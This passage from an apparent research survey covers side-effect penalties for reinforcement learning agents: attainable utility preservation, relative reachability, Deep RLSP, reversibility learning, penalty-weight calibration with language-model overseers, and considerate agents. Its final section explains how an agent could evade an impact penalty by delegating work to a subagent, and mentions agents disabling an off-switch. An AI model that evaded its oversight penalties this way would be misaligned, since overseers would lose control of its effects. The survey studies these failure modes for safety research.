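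### Would more auxiliary rewards help?

The researchers also tried two, four and eight auxiliary reward functions. To their surprise, using more than two worked poorly, even though adding functions in the gridworlds had reduced side effects without hurting performance on the task.

The comparison doesn't show whether several different goals would protect more of the board, because these runs used the default encoder. That encoder produces one number, so every auxiliary reward function was that number or a multiple of it, and the agent learned several Q-functions for what was effectively one goal. The result is also puzzling, since averaging several copies of one penalty should make little difference.

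Encoders that output more numbers would allow different goals, but they generally led to more side effects. Turner and colleagues found that the resulting auxiliary rewards were harder to learn, and they presume this made the Q-functions inaccurate. An inaccurate Q-function penalizes harmless actions and fails to penalize harmful ones.

"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" also tested a version of AUP that replaced the encoder with a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image. This version cut side effects by 48% in the spawner task and matched AUP's reward there, but it made little difference in the other tasks. An arbitrary reward can be enough in some tasks, but the structure that the autoencoder finds seems to matter in others.

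A single auxiliary reward may be enough because attainable utilities are correlated. If so, AUP's weak results on two of the tasks suggest that the correlation varies between tasks.

### A network that takes a state and a goal

The future task method needs the value of every possible goal from every state. Krakovna and colleagues approximated these values with a single network, called a universal value function approximator. One half of the network turns the agent's current state into five numbers, and the other half does the same for the goal. The network multiplies the two sets together pair by pair, adds the products and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1, which estimates how easily the agent can reach the goal.

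The network generalizes from one goal to similar goals, so the agent doesn't need a table of all pairs. The agent stores 100 states it has encountered. After each step, it draws ten of them as goals and moves its estimate for each toward the discounted value of the best next action. New states occasionally replace old ones.

The reference agent adds little work, because the same network can estimate values from the agent's state and from the baseline state.

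The researchers ran 50 random seeds in the same gridworlds. They measured interfering acts per episode in Sushi and side effects per episode in the other gridworlds, and they included the reference agent.

| Environment | No auxiliary reward | Exact method | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Soko-coin, 2 boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Soko-coin, 3 boxes | 3 | out of memory | 1.04 |

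The network allowed the method to run with three boxes, where it prevented about two-thirds of the side effects. But it is less reliable than the exact version, and the agent still broke the room's only vase in about one episode in eight.

The results also get worse as the environments become more complicated. The agent caused 12% of the possible side effects in Vase, 22% in Box, 27% with two boxes and 35% with three. Krakovna and colleagues claim only that the approximation "shows some promise" for scaling up. They used a very small network, with 30 units in each hidden layer, and a larger environment would presumably need a bigger network. The trend is still a reason for caution, because even the three-box level is tiny compared with SafeLife.

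The reference agent remained useful despite the errors. Without it, the network agent interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode instead of 0.05. In the other environments, where nothing moves by itself, it made no difference.

### Simulating the past backwards

RLSP faces a different difficulty because it has to consider what Alice did before the robot arrived. If it sampled pasts at random, it would have to discard nearly all of them because they wouldn't end with the room in its observed state. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, by Lindner and colleagues, introduces Deep RLSP, which works backwards from the observed state so that it generates only pasts that end there.

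Each backward step uses two learned models. The inverse policy predicts the action Alice just took from the state she ended up in. The inverse dynamics model then predicts the state she was in before that action. Repeating these predictions produces a possible past.

The algorithm compares these pasts with what its current guess about Alice's reward would predict:

1. It simulates several pasts backwards from the observed state and adds up the features along each one.
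2. It takes the earliest state in each past and simulates forwards from there, with Alice acting on the guessed reward.
3. It raises the weight of features that were more common in the backward simulations, and lowers the weight of those that were more common in the forward ones.

Suppose the algorithm's current estimate is that Alice likes broken vases, but the robot finds a whole one. The backward simulations contain a whole vase because the observed state does, while in the forward simulations Alice breaks it. Because of this difference, the algorithm lowers the weight on broken vases, as the exact method does.

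Lindner and colleagues also replace hand-chosen features with learned ones. An autoencoder compresses each state into a set of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The algorithm learns the features before it uses the observed state.

Deep RLSP still needs a simulator that runs forwards, both to generate training data and to correct errors in the backward models. The backward models also ignore where Alice started. Lindner and colleagues give the example of seeing her leave the San Francisco airport. Which flight she took depends on whether she started in New York or Tokyo, but Deep RLSP doesn't use her starting point even when it is known. In principle, it could infer a past in which she did nothing at all, although this did not happen in the experiments.

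### Tests on simulated robots

The researchers first ran Deep RLSP in the original gridworlds, including the vase and train rooms. It recovered the desired behavior in every room where exact RLSP had done so. They supplied the hand-chosen features for this test because they did not expect an autoencoder to find the right ones. For instance, nothing about a purple door's appearance marks it as more important than any other location on the grid.

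They then tested Deep RLSP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with robots that move continuously. They trained one policy on the true reward and gave Deep RLSP a single state from its behavior, including the position and speed of each joint. The table gives the average true reward of the policies learned from one state.

| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Reward for resembling the observed state | GAIL |
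|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" runs forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| One-legged hopper, episode ends if it falls | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, penalty if it falls | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

GAIL, a standard method for imitating demonstrations, learned a good policy only for the pendulum, even though it also received the action and the state that followed. Deep RLSP learned recognizable behavior in every task, though well short of expert level. The hopper's very low score in the first version is partly due to the rule that an episode ends when the robot falls, which gives a robot that jumps and falls over less time to score than one that stands still.

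The fourth column gives results for an agent that doesn't simulate the past and is rewarded only for reaching states whose features resemble those of the observed state. This agent beat Deep RLSP in both running tasks and both versions of the hopper, which weakens the case for simulating the past. A snapshot of a running cheetah includes its speed, so an agent rewarded for matching the snapshot learns to run.

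Simulating the past made more difference for unusual skills. From one state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and move slowly forward, although it sometimes fell. Agents that only imitated that state learned nothing similar. From one state of a jumping cheetah, Deep RLSP learned to hop erratically, and it needed 50 states to come close to the original jump.

None of the MuJoCo tasks contains anything the robot could break, so these results concern learning a task from a state, not avoiding side effects. Lindner and colleagues mention avoiding side effects as a possible use. They found the backward models hard to train and limited the simulated past to ten steps because errors build up with each step. This limit is a serious restriction in the vase example, because Alice may not have passed the vase in the last ten steps.

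### Learning reversibility from the order of events

An agent can learn which changes are irreversible without estimating how to reach any state. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposed detecting disruptions that are hard to undo, such as breaking a vase, by learning the direction in which time runs in an environment. The method learns a quantity that tends to increase over time, so a sharp rise indicates a change that is unlikely to reverse.

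*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) estimates reversibility by training a network to predict which of two shuffled observations from the agent's experience came first. If the agent moves a chair back and forth, either position can come first, so the network can do no better than chance. A whole vase always comes before a broken one, so the network can learn the order. When the network predicts the order with high confidence, the agent treats the change as irreversible.

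A theorem connects this guess to reversibility. Let φ be the probability that an agent following its usual policy returns to state s after taking action a. Let φ̄ be the probability that, of s and a state reached by taking a, s is the one that comes later. They prove that

φ̄ ≥ φ/2

If φ̄ is 0.05, the agent has at most a 10% chance of returning to s. The bound is twice φ̄ because each order occurs only about half the time, even when the agent can go back and forth forever.

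This bound concerns what the agent usually does rather than what it could do, so moving a chair would look irreversible if the agent never moved it back. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore assume that the agent's policy stays somewhat random. If it takes every action with a probability of at least ρ, then φ̄ is at least ρ^K/2 for any action it could undo within K steps. With ρ at 0.05 and K at 3, that is only about 0.00006. The guarantee is therefore very weak for changes that take many steps to undo, and in Sokoban an agent may need 17 moves to reverse a single push.

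The reversibility estimate has two uses. Reversibility-aware exploration penalizes the agent for changes that look irreversible, but the agent can still make one if the reward is high enough. Reversibility-aware control rejects actions that look too hard to reverse and draws another action instead. This hard constraint would stop a cook from breaking eggs, even when the recipe requires it.

The test most like a side effects problem was Turf, a 10-by-10 grid where the agent received a reward for reaching a goal and permanently spoiled any grass it stepped on. An ordinary agent walked across the grass, while one with the penalty learned to stay on a stone path. An agent with the hard constraint spoiled no grass even during training, although it learned more slowly. However, its network had already learned from the movements of a random agent, which presumably spoiled a lot of grass.

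In Sokoban, the penalty helped an agent solve all 1,000 test levels, each with four boxes. Sokoban is harder than Turf, but trapping a box usually makes the level unsolvable, so the specified reward already discourages it. The result shows that a network can recognize irreversible pushes, but it doesn't show that the penalty prevents damage the reward ignores.

In one experiment, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart. The researchers let it choose actions at random but blocked those that a network predicted to be irreversible, and it kept the pole up almost indefinitely. The network had learned only from random attempts that lasted 20 steps on average. The pole falling is the main irreversible event in this environment, so avoiding irreversible actions also keeps the pole balanced.

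Unlike the unreachability penalty, this one applies to each irreversible step separately, so an agent that has already broken eggs still has a reason to avoid breaking a vase. Neither penalty measures how much the agent loses. In Turf, every step that the network classed as irreversible received a penalty of between 0.08 and 0.1, regardless of how much the step destroyed.

It also has no inaction baseline. The network doesn't distinguish the agent's effects from anybody else's, so in the Sushi level the agent would again have a reason to interfere. This problem can't show up in Turf because only the agent changes anything there.

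*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes other parts of the design. The network learns from observations within a fixed number of steps of each other, which can hide changes that take longer to undo. A single threshold for the whole environment also has to suit very different situations. The paper instead proposes a running estimate of reversibility over a chosen number of steps, and a rollback that keeps irreversible mistakes from affecting later learning. The objection to the fixed window makes sense in principle, but in Sokoban, Grinsztajn and colleagues got identical performance with windows of 15 steps and of up to 120.

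Robotics researchers have a more immediate use for such estimates, because a robot that gets stuck can't continue learning. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognize states the robot can't get out of, so that a person can step in. This protects the robot's training more than its surroundings, because a robot can break a vase it doesn't need for its task without getting stuck.

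### Reading preferences from a scene

Recent work on household robots uses the idea behind RLSP, that the way people leave a room shows what they want. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) presents ContextSortLM, a model that decides where objects belong in a partly arranged environment. It infers the user's preferences from earlier observations and the current scene, and can adapt to a new user without asking them anything.

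If somebody keeps all their mugs on one shelf, a robot can reasonably put the next mug there. This resembles RLSP's inference in the apple room. Such reasoning doesn't help with the vase, because a robot can know where an object belongs without knowing how much its owner would mind if it broke.

Models that infer preferences from images may also mistake irrelevant details for part of the preference. This risk didn't arise in the gridworlds, where designers supplied the features. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested whether models could infer a person's unstated preferences from demonstrations and apply them in another room. On preferences about the order of actions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.21 in the same room and 52.10 in a different one. A weaker model, EILEV, fell from 37.53 to 32.69. These drops suggest that the models had partly learned the room's background and layout instead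 of the person's rule. Describing the demonstrations in words helped, because it forced the models to leave out details specific to the room.

These models use observations of people acting, which contain much more information than the single state RLSP uses. A single frame doesn't reveal a preference about the order of actions, so a robot that sees only the finished room would have to reconstruct what happened, as Deep RLSP tries to do.

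Other designers use the scene for context and get the preferences from the user. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), a vision-language model identifies the type of room, the objects in it, the lighting and whether anybody is present. The user states a preference in ordinary language, such as keeping further away from people in crowded areas, and the robot uses the scene to work out when it applies. The robot doesn't have to guess what people want from how a room looks, but it protects only what somebody has thought to mention.

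## Setting the weight of the penalty

Every method in the previous sections combines a term for the task with a term for everything else, so the designer has to choose how to weight them. The agent breaks the vase if the penalty weight is too low and does nothing if it is too high. In RLSP, λ multiplies the specified reward instead, so a high λ puts the vase at risk.

Penalty weights in different papers are hard to compare. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues prove that a designer who multiplies the specified reward by ten must also multiply the penalty weight by ten to get the same behavior. They gave their agents a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, whereas Krakovna and colleagues gave 50. Even the weights for attainable utility preservation (AUP) differ widely, from 0.67 in the original gridworlds to 0.01 when Turner and colleagues returned to two of them in 2022. The smaller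 weight doesn't mean the later agents were less cautious, because the later version did not divide the penalty by the total no-op value and multiplied the task reward by 0.004.

### When no weight works

In the vase room from the first section, any β between about 0.057 and 0.30 led the agent to spare the vase but break the eggs. Whether such a range exists depends on the deviation measure.

Suppose an agent has to make an omelette and carry it to a table. It earns 1 if it breaks a vase on the way and 0.9 if it goes around. A relative reachability penalty, multiplied by a weight β, is subtracted once, at the end, and a broken egg counts the same as a broken vase. With one egg, the penalty before weighting is 0.5 if the vase survives and 0.75 if it breaks. Going around is better than doing nothing if β is below 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and better than breaking the vase if β is above 0.1/0.25 = 0.4.

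| Eggs in the omelette | Going around beats doing nothing if β is below | Going around beats breaking the vase if β is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.6 |

With three eggs, no weight gives the desired behavior. As the designer lowers β, the agent does nothing until β reaches about 1.07, and then it makes the omelette and breaks the vase. This happens because each breakage adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before.

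Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in a chemical plant. An agent receives a reward for production and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions produce harmless waste, such as oxygen, and others produce toxic waste, but the penalty depends only on the mass. If λ is high, the plant stands idle. If λ is lower, the agent may choose a reaction that releases less waste in total but more toxic waste.

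They expect the same difficulty in chaotic environments, where even ordinary movement changes a great deal. If walking across a room eventually alters the weather, the penalty for walking may be as large as the penalty for real damage. A weight low enough to let the agent walk then does little to prevent the damage.

### How researchers chose the weight

Krakovna and colleagues used the hidden performance score to choose a separate β for each penalty they compared, including relative reachability, in each environment. Shah and colleagues also tuned the tradeoff for each method. They judged the resulting behavior by the true reward and presumably used it for the tuning too.

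This is a fair way to compare methods, since each one is tested at its best weight. But designers can't do this in deployment, because nobody has a formula for the true reward. If they had one, they could give it to the agent instead of using a penalty.

Two other procedures need much less information, because the designer only has to recognize whether the agent is doing its job. In the future task experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β at which the agent still completed its current task. For AUP, Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent behaves effectively. Starting with a high weight is also safer, because an agent whose penalty is weighted too heavily is useless but usually harmless. By contrast, small values of λ brought the side effect back in the crate level.

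Lindner and colleagues object that a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may jump from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe. In the vase room, if the designer starts at 0.95 and subtracts 0.3 each time, the agent makes no omelette at 0.35 and breaks the vase at 0.05. Repeatedly dividing the weight by a constant factor below about 5 would work better here, because at least one weight would fall in the range where the agent makes the omelette and leaves the vase intact. But the designer doesn't know how wide that range is, and Lindner and colleagues cite Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that it can be very small and hard to find safely.

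The designer may not notice the jump either, since an agent that breaks the vase also completes its task. In the three-egg example, both procedures would produce a weight at which the agent breaks the vase. The future task procedure also conflicts with what β is supposed to mean. If β is the importance of future tasks relative to the current one, it shouldn't depend on how many side effects the current task requires.

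For SafeLife, Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on the easiest cell-creation task and then used them on all four tasks. A designer could similarly choose a weight by measuring the damage in a test environment, and hope that it suits the real one. The researchers did not try other weights on the red-cell removal task, where AUP made only a modest difference, so a different weight might have done better there.

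### What happens at high weights

In the AUP gridworlds, if λ is above 1, the agent never finishes its task because the penalty for ending the episode is too large. This limit is the same in every level and for every set of auxiliary reward functions because the penalty is scaled by the total no-op value. The designer therefore knows the upper limit on λ before training, but not the lower one.

The SafeLife version has no such scaling, so Turner and colleagues had to find by experiment how large λ could be. When they increased its final value from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving.

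At those weights, the agent may stand still even when a better policy exists. Turner and colleagues explain that if the penalty for side effects grows too large, the agent doesn't have time to adapt its policy and chooses inaction to escape the penalty. They therefore raise λ gradually during training, so that the agent first learns the task and then learns to do it with fewer side effects. The result depends on how fast λ rises as well as on its final value.

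### A weight based on when the correction comes

In 2019, Turner and colleagues loosely interpreted the penalty's weight, λ, as the designer's doubt about the specified reward. In 2022, Turner and colleagues gave λ a more exact meaning by modeling the specification game as a "delayed specification assistance game", in which the designers announce the true reward function with probability p at each step.

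Before the announcement, as the section on attainable utility explained, the agent should value each state at (1 − p) times its average reward plus p times its average attainable utility. Dividing by 1 − p and subtracting a comparison value that the agent can't affect leaves the best policy unchanged and gives

average reward − [p/(1 − p)] · (attainable utility by default − attainable utility now)

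where "by default" means in the state the agent would have reached under some fixed comparison policy. The penalty weight is therefore p/(1 − p). If the designers expect to correct the agent after n steps on average, p is 1/n and the weight is 1/(n − 1). That is about 0.11 for an average wait of 10 steps, 0.010 for 100 and 0.001 for 1,000. These weights are small, but they multiply attainable utility, which adds up rewards over many later steps.

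In this model, the weight depends only on the expected wait before the correction. Doubts about the specified reward affect which reward functions count as plausible, and therefore the averages. As the expected wait grows without limit, the weight approaches zero. The agent then does best by maximizing the average reward, however unsure the designers are about the true one.

A single fixed weight is correct only because p, the chance that the correction arrives at any given step, is constant. Turner and colleagues justify a constant p by maximum entropy, since it requires the fewest assumptions when designers know only the average wait. If the correction were certain to come at step 100, the agent would need to be ready only then, so it could make a mess at step 10 as long as it cleaned up in time.

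The formula doesn't give the λ to use for AUP, because the two penalties differ. AUP penalizes the absolute change caused by each action, while the formula's penalty is signed and compares the current state with a default that runs from the start. Turner and colleagues did not use the formula in their own experiments, where they set λ to 0.01 and corrected the agents at step 10. They claim only that the result helps to explain the role of the weight, and concede that the plausible reward functions are also hard to specify.

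### Adjusting the weight during deployment

A designer who can't choose a weight may still be able to say how much harm is acceptable. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ can stand for a constraint. It is then a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which an agent with a penalty behaves the same as one with a fixed limit on harm. The designer could therefore state the limit and let an algorithm find the weight.

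*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) does this with a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight. It keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the auxiliary Q-values with scores from any source, such as a smaller language model or a hand-written safety check. The paper calls these sources overseers. At each step t, the algorithm does the following:

1. The main agent gives every available action a a utility U(a). One of the actions is a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing.
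2. Each overseer i gives every action a score q_i(a).
3. The penalty for an action is Δ(a) = Σ_i |q_i(a) − q_i(baseline)|.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest U(a) − λ_t · Δ(a).
5. The algorithm observes the loss ℓ_t, a number from 0 (no harm) to 1, and sets λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α).

α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η determines how fast the weight λ changes. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a harmless step lowers λ by 0.005 and a step with a loss of 1 raises it by 0.095. These changes cancel out when one step in twenty has a loss of 1 and the rest are harmless.

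The guarantee is that after n steps, the average loss is at most

α + [(λ_safe − λ_0)/η + 1]/n

where λ_0 is the initial weight and λ_safe is a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline action. The proof is short. By the update rule, the total loss equals αn plus the total rise in λ divided by η. Once λ reaches λ_safe, the agent takes only the baseline action, which causes no loss, so λ can't rise more than η beyond that point. If λ_safe is 1, λ_0 is 0 and η is 0.1, the bound for a target of 0.05 is 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.061 after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks.

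The guarantee rests on three main assumptions:

- **The baseline action is harmless in every state.** This fails for the car on the winding road, where doing nothing causes a crash.
- **The algorithm observes the loss after every step.** If it learns of each loss up to D steps late, the bound rises by D/n. Random errors in the observed loss also loosen it, but this effect shrinks over time if the errors average out to zero.
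- **Every other action gets a different score from the baseline from at least one overseer.** If all the overseers score a harmful action the same as the baseline, no weight can stop the agent from taking it. If the scores differ only slightly, λ_safe is large and the bound takes longer to become useful.

The researchers tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games with labels for unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful the actions were, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each watching for one kind of problem, such as dishonesty. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

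| Agent | Violations | Highest λ | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | – | 35.0 |

The violation rates were close to the targets, and the algorithm raised λ further for stricter targets. With the 15% target, the agent committed far fewer violations than the unpenalized agent and lost no reward. In a separate experiment with a coding agent, the rate of harmful outcomes stayed within 4 percentage points of every target.

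These games have no action for doing nothing, so the researchers used whichever action had the fewest violations as the baseline. To find it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 count the violations for every available action before the agent chose. A designer who had these counts could penalize violations directly. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can find a suitable weight, but not that it can prevent harms nobody has defined.

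Online calibration requires less knowledge than a search using the true reward, because it doesn't need a formula for what people want. But somebody or something must still recognize harm after it happens. If nobody notices that the vase is broken, the algorithm records a loss of zero and lowers λ.

Even with perfect detection, the weight λ keeps falling as long as nothing goes wrong, until the agent causes harm again. Under the basic update rule, λ can become negative, which would reward the agent for actions that the overseers score differently from the baseline. The coding experiment prevented this by keeping λ at or above zero.

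A limit on average harm suits small, frequent harms. It does little to protect a single irreplaceable vase, because λ rises only after the vase has broken. The paper acknowledges that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommends monitoring individual actions separately for those.

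## Whose options are protected, and which harms are missed

Relative reachability, attainable utility and the future task reward all detect harm through changes in what the agent itself could do. A deviation measure could also track what people can do, but *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) points out that all the measures Krakovna and colleagues suggested concern what the agent can reach.

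Preserving the agent's abilities protects people, as Turner hopes it will, only if whatever people lose also makes the agent less able to do something. It is easy to think of cases where that isn't true.

### Where Alice's losses and the agent's come apart

Suppose a robot locks Alice's workshop, keeps the only key and goes on with its work, leaving Alice unable to get in. The robot could unlock the door and put the key back in two extra steps. If γ_r is 0.99, the relative reachability penalty is at most 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. Without discounting, it is zero.

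The robot could undo this harm at any time, but it has almost no reason to. The measure depends on what the robot is able to do, so it misses the harm to Alice if the robot never actually unlocks the door. Inaction rollouts don't help, because the robot can still unlock the door however long it waits.

Other losses matter to Alice but don't change what the robot can do. Suppose the robot kills a plant that her grandmother gave her, and it could buy another of the same kind. If the robot describes the room by the kinds of plants in it, it can still reach every state it could reach before. A more detailed description would register the loss, but it would also register the replacement of one supermarket basil plant with another.

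The agent can also lose options through a change that Alice would welcome. If it finds spoiled food in a cupboard and throws it away, it can no longer reach any state where the food is there. Undiscounted relative reachability gives this a penalty of 0.5, the same as breaking the only vase in a room.

### Rewarding the agent for what others can do

Alamdari and colleagues define a negative side effect as one that impedes the future wellbeing or agency of other agents, who may be people. This definition is narrower than one that counts every change the task doesn't require. They build on a remark in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, or harm to others.

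In their setup, one agent learns a task and finishes it before anyone else acts. The others behave in fixed ways that the agent can't influence through incentives. The standard example is a shared student kitchen. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) describes a robot chef in this kitchen, which should clean up after cooking and leave some milk if others might need it.

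At each step, the agent receives α₁ · r₁(s,a,s′), where r₁ is its own reward. On the step that ends its task, it receives

α₁ · r₁(s,a,s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the reward that somebody else can expect to collect if the agent leaves the world in state s′. The agent doesn't know exactly what others want, so it averages over several possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set the weights on its own reward and other people's. Without discounting, the simplest form of the future task reward is a special case of this formula in which every V describes the agent itself.

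The agent doesn't need to know how many people there are or what actions they can take. The value functions might belong to different people or represent several guesses about one person. But somebody has to supply the value functions and their probabilities.

When value is averaged across people, a gain to one person can cancel out a loss to another. Suppose two people are equally likely to cook next, each would need 10 steps, and every step has a reward of −1. The agent can move the pans so that one person needs 6 steps and the other needs 14. The average value stays at −10, so the agent has no reason to leave the pans where they were.

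Alamdari and colleagues offer two alternatives. One uses only the lowest of the possible values, which falls from −10 to −14. The other replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s_0), the value of the starting state. The agent then gets no credit for the person who gains, and the average falls to −12. Even this alternative allows some harm. In the first version of *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) note that the agent might cause a negative side effect and do just enough good to make up for it.

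The extra term can also give the agent a reason never to finish, because it counts the state the agent leaves behind only when the task ends. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, r₁ is negative at every step and the agent can finish from every state. An agent that might go on forever would then have an expected total reward of negative infinity, so any policy that is certain to finish is better.

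### What considerate agents did in the experiments

Alamdari and colleagues compared three agents in a small simulated kitchen. The first had only its specified reward. The second also considered future tasks, but as if it would do them itself. The third, the considerate agent, used the next cook's value function. The table shows how many extra steps each agent took, then how many the next cook needed.

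| Situation | Specified reward only | Own future tasks | Next cook's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open fridge spoils the food | 0, can't finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The next cook is allergic to peanuts | 0, can't finish | 1, can't finish | 2, 0 |
| The next cook is shorter | 0, can't finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

If both cooks have the same abilities, the agent closes the fridge regardless of whose future tasks it considers. After cooking with peanuts, an agent that considers only its own future tasks wipes the kitchen down in one step, which would be enough for a cook without an allergy, but the considerate agent takes two steps to disinfect it. In the third situation, the tall agent may put the salt on the top shelf if it expects to be the next cook.

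The middle column doesn't test the full future task method, because that agent had no reference agent. But a reference agent has the same abilities as the agent itself, so it wouldn't have been allergic either. A more important limitation is that the considerate agent knew exactly what the next cook wanted. The experiment shows how useful this information is, but not how an agent could get it.

The 2021 paper also lets two agents act at the same time. Each needs the only key to make a box in a factory. The learning agent receives its own reward plus α₂ times the other agent's. If it leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the other agent, which can't finish, scores −123. Returning the key lowers its own score by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so it does this if α₂ is above 1/90. Letting the other agent use the key first lowers its score by another 8 and raises the other's by another 8, so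 it waits only if α₂ is above 1.

A little consideration therefore helps a lot here, but more isn't always better. When the agents took turns and α₂ was large, the first agent carried extra materials to the factory for the second, which lowered its own reward by more than it raised the second agent's.

Protecting one person can also restrict another. In another example, the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever anybody walks through it. If the agent gives the owner's reward a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. If the weight is 10, it builds a fence, although this reduces its reward by 50, and a third agent then has to take the longer path too. The designer has to decide whether that is fair.

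The weights also have to make different people's rewards comparable. Otherwise, if one person's value function uses numbers ten times as large as another's, the agent gives that person ten times the influence. Alamdari and colleagues recognize this as an old philosophical problem and don't claim to solve it.

### Protecting options without knowing what people want

Alamdari and colleagues also tested an agent that needs less information because it considers only whether others could *start* their tasks. It replaces V(s′) with 1 if a task can begin in s′ and 0 if it can't. In their test, five others might need the key to a mail room, but some of them can't enter certain rooms. With α₂ at 1, the agent left the key in the nearest place, where two of the five could get it. At 5, it chose a place open to four of them, and at 25 it walked to the common area, where all five could get it.

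In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues apply the same principle to symbolic planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions instead of learning by trial and error. They define types of negative side effects by their impact on other agents' agency and search for plans that minimize those side effects.

Designers could also reward the agent for a person's empowerment, her ability to control what happens. Alamdari and colleagues report that Du and colleagues tried this in 2020 and that it sometimes helped people more than inferring their goals. The robot with the key to Alice's workshop would have a reason to give it back, even without knowing what she makes there. But Alamdari and colleagues point out that features people don't care about controlling may affect the measure.

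### Changing what people know

A robot can make it harder for Alice to cook without damaging anything in the kitchen, by moving things to places where she won't look. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) call this an epistemic side effect, a change in what somebody knows or believes that isn't part of the agent's objective. Measures based on the robot's own abilities are poorly suited to detecting such effects, because the robot knows where it put everything.

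Epistemic side effects can create false beliefs or leave people ignorant of something they used to know. True beliefs can be harmful too. Klassen and colleagues imagine that Bob wrongly thinks the mall is closed during a pandemic. When his virtual assistant tells him it is open, he goes there and gets infected.

They adapt the considerate agent's reward so that it depends on what Alice has seen. At the end of its task, the robot receives

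α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s′)]

where h is everything Alice observed while the robot was working, and the average is over her possible value functions. An ordinary value function V(s′) isn't enough. The state s′ determines what will happen when Alice acts, but she chooses her actions based on h. If she saw nothing, she will look for the dishes in their old cupboard even if s′ has them in another one.

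In the experiments, Alice couldn't see inside closed cupboards or observe the robot's actions. Klassen and colleagues compared their robot with one that considered only its own task and one that considered Alice but assumed she could see everything. The table shows how much reward Alice lost.

| Situation | Own task only | Assumes Alice sees everything | Considers what she has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
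| She needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| She needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She needs the dishes and checks only one cupboard | can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The robot that planned only for its own task put everything in one cupboard to save time. The robot that planned as if Alice could see everything put it all in the other cupboard, which would have been closer for her. Only the third robot put each item back where she expected it, because it was uncertain which item she would need. It also went around the warning sign, which the others knocked over.

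In the last situation, the third robot kept Alice from getting sick by closing the cupboard so that she wouldn't find the food and eat it. A person would probably have warned her instead of hiding the food.

Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible policies for Alice by hand, and they suggest that inverse reinforcement learning might supply them in future. Their formula discourages false beliefs only when those beliefs lower her expected reward. If the robot broke a cup and hid the pieces, and Alice never missed the cup, her false belief wouldn't count against the robot. Penalizing every change in her beliefs would also be wrong, because she ought to find out if the robot breaks something.

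### When the agent's measured ability stays the same

Even if only the agent's own abilities mattered, measuring them might not be enough to restrain a capable agent. In Stuart Armstrong's example from the discussion of baselines, an agent hands its work to a second agent and then does nothing. His *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) treats this as one case of a general problem. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. Its measured ability then stays the same while something it has already started changes the world.

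Armstrong compares this to someone who keeps very little cash but carries a bank card. An observer who measured wealth by counting the cash would get a low total, however much the person could withdraw.

Including the abilities of whatever the agent has set in motion would not be a simple fix, because the designer would have to say in advance what counts as another agent and what it could do. Armstrong asks how a programmed machine differs from a rolling boulder in this respect. The laws of physics determine where each one goes, and it makes little sense to ask where the boulder could have decided to go.

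How badly a penalty fails depends on its baseline and on whether it penalizes gaining or losing abilities. Armstrong finds that the agent can avoid both kinds of penalty with the stepwise baseline. With the inaction baseline, a penalty for losing abilities still works in his examples, but a penalty for gaining them doesn't fully constrain the agent. This is a problem for attainable utility preservation, which penalizes gains to keep the agent from disabling its off-switch.

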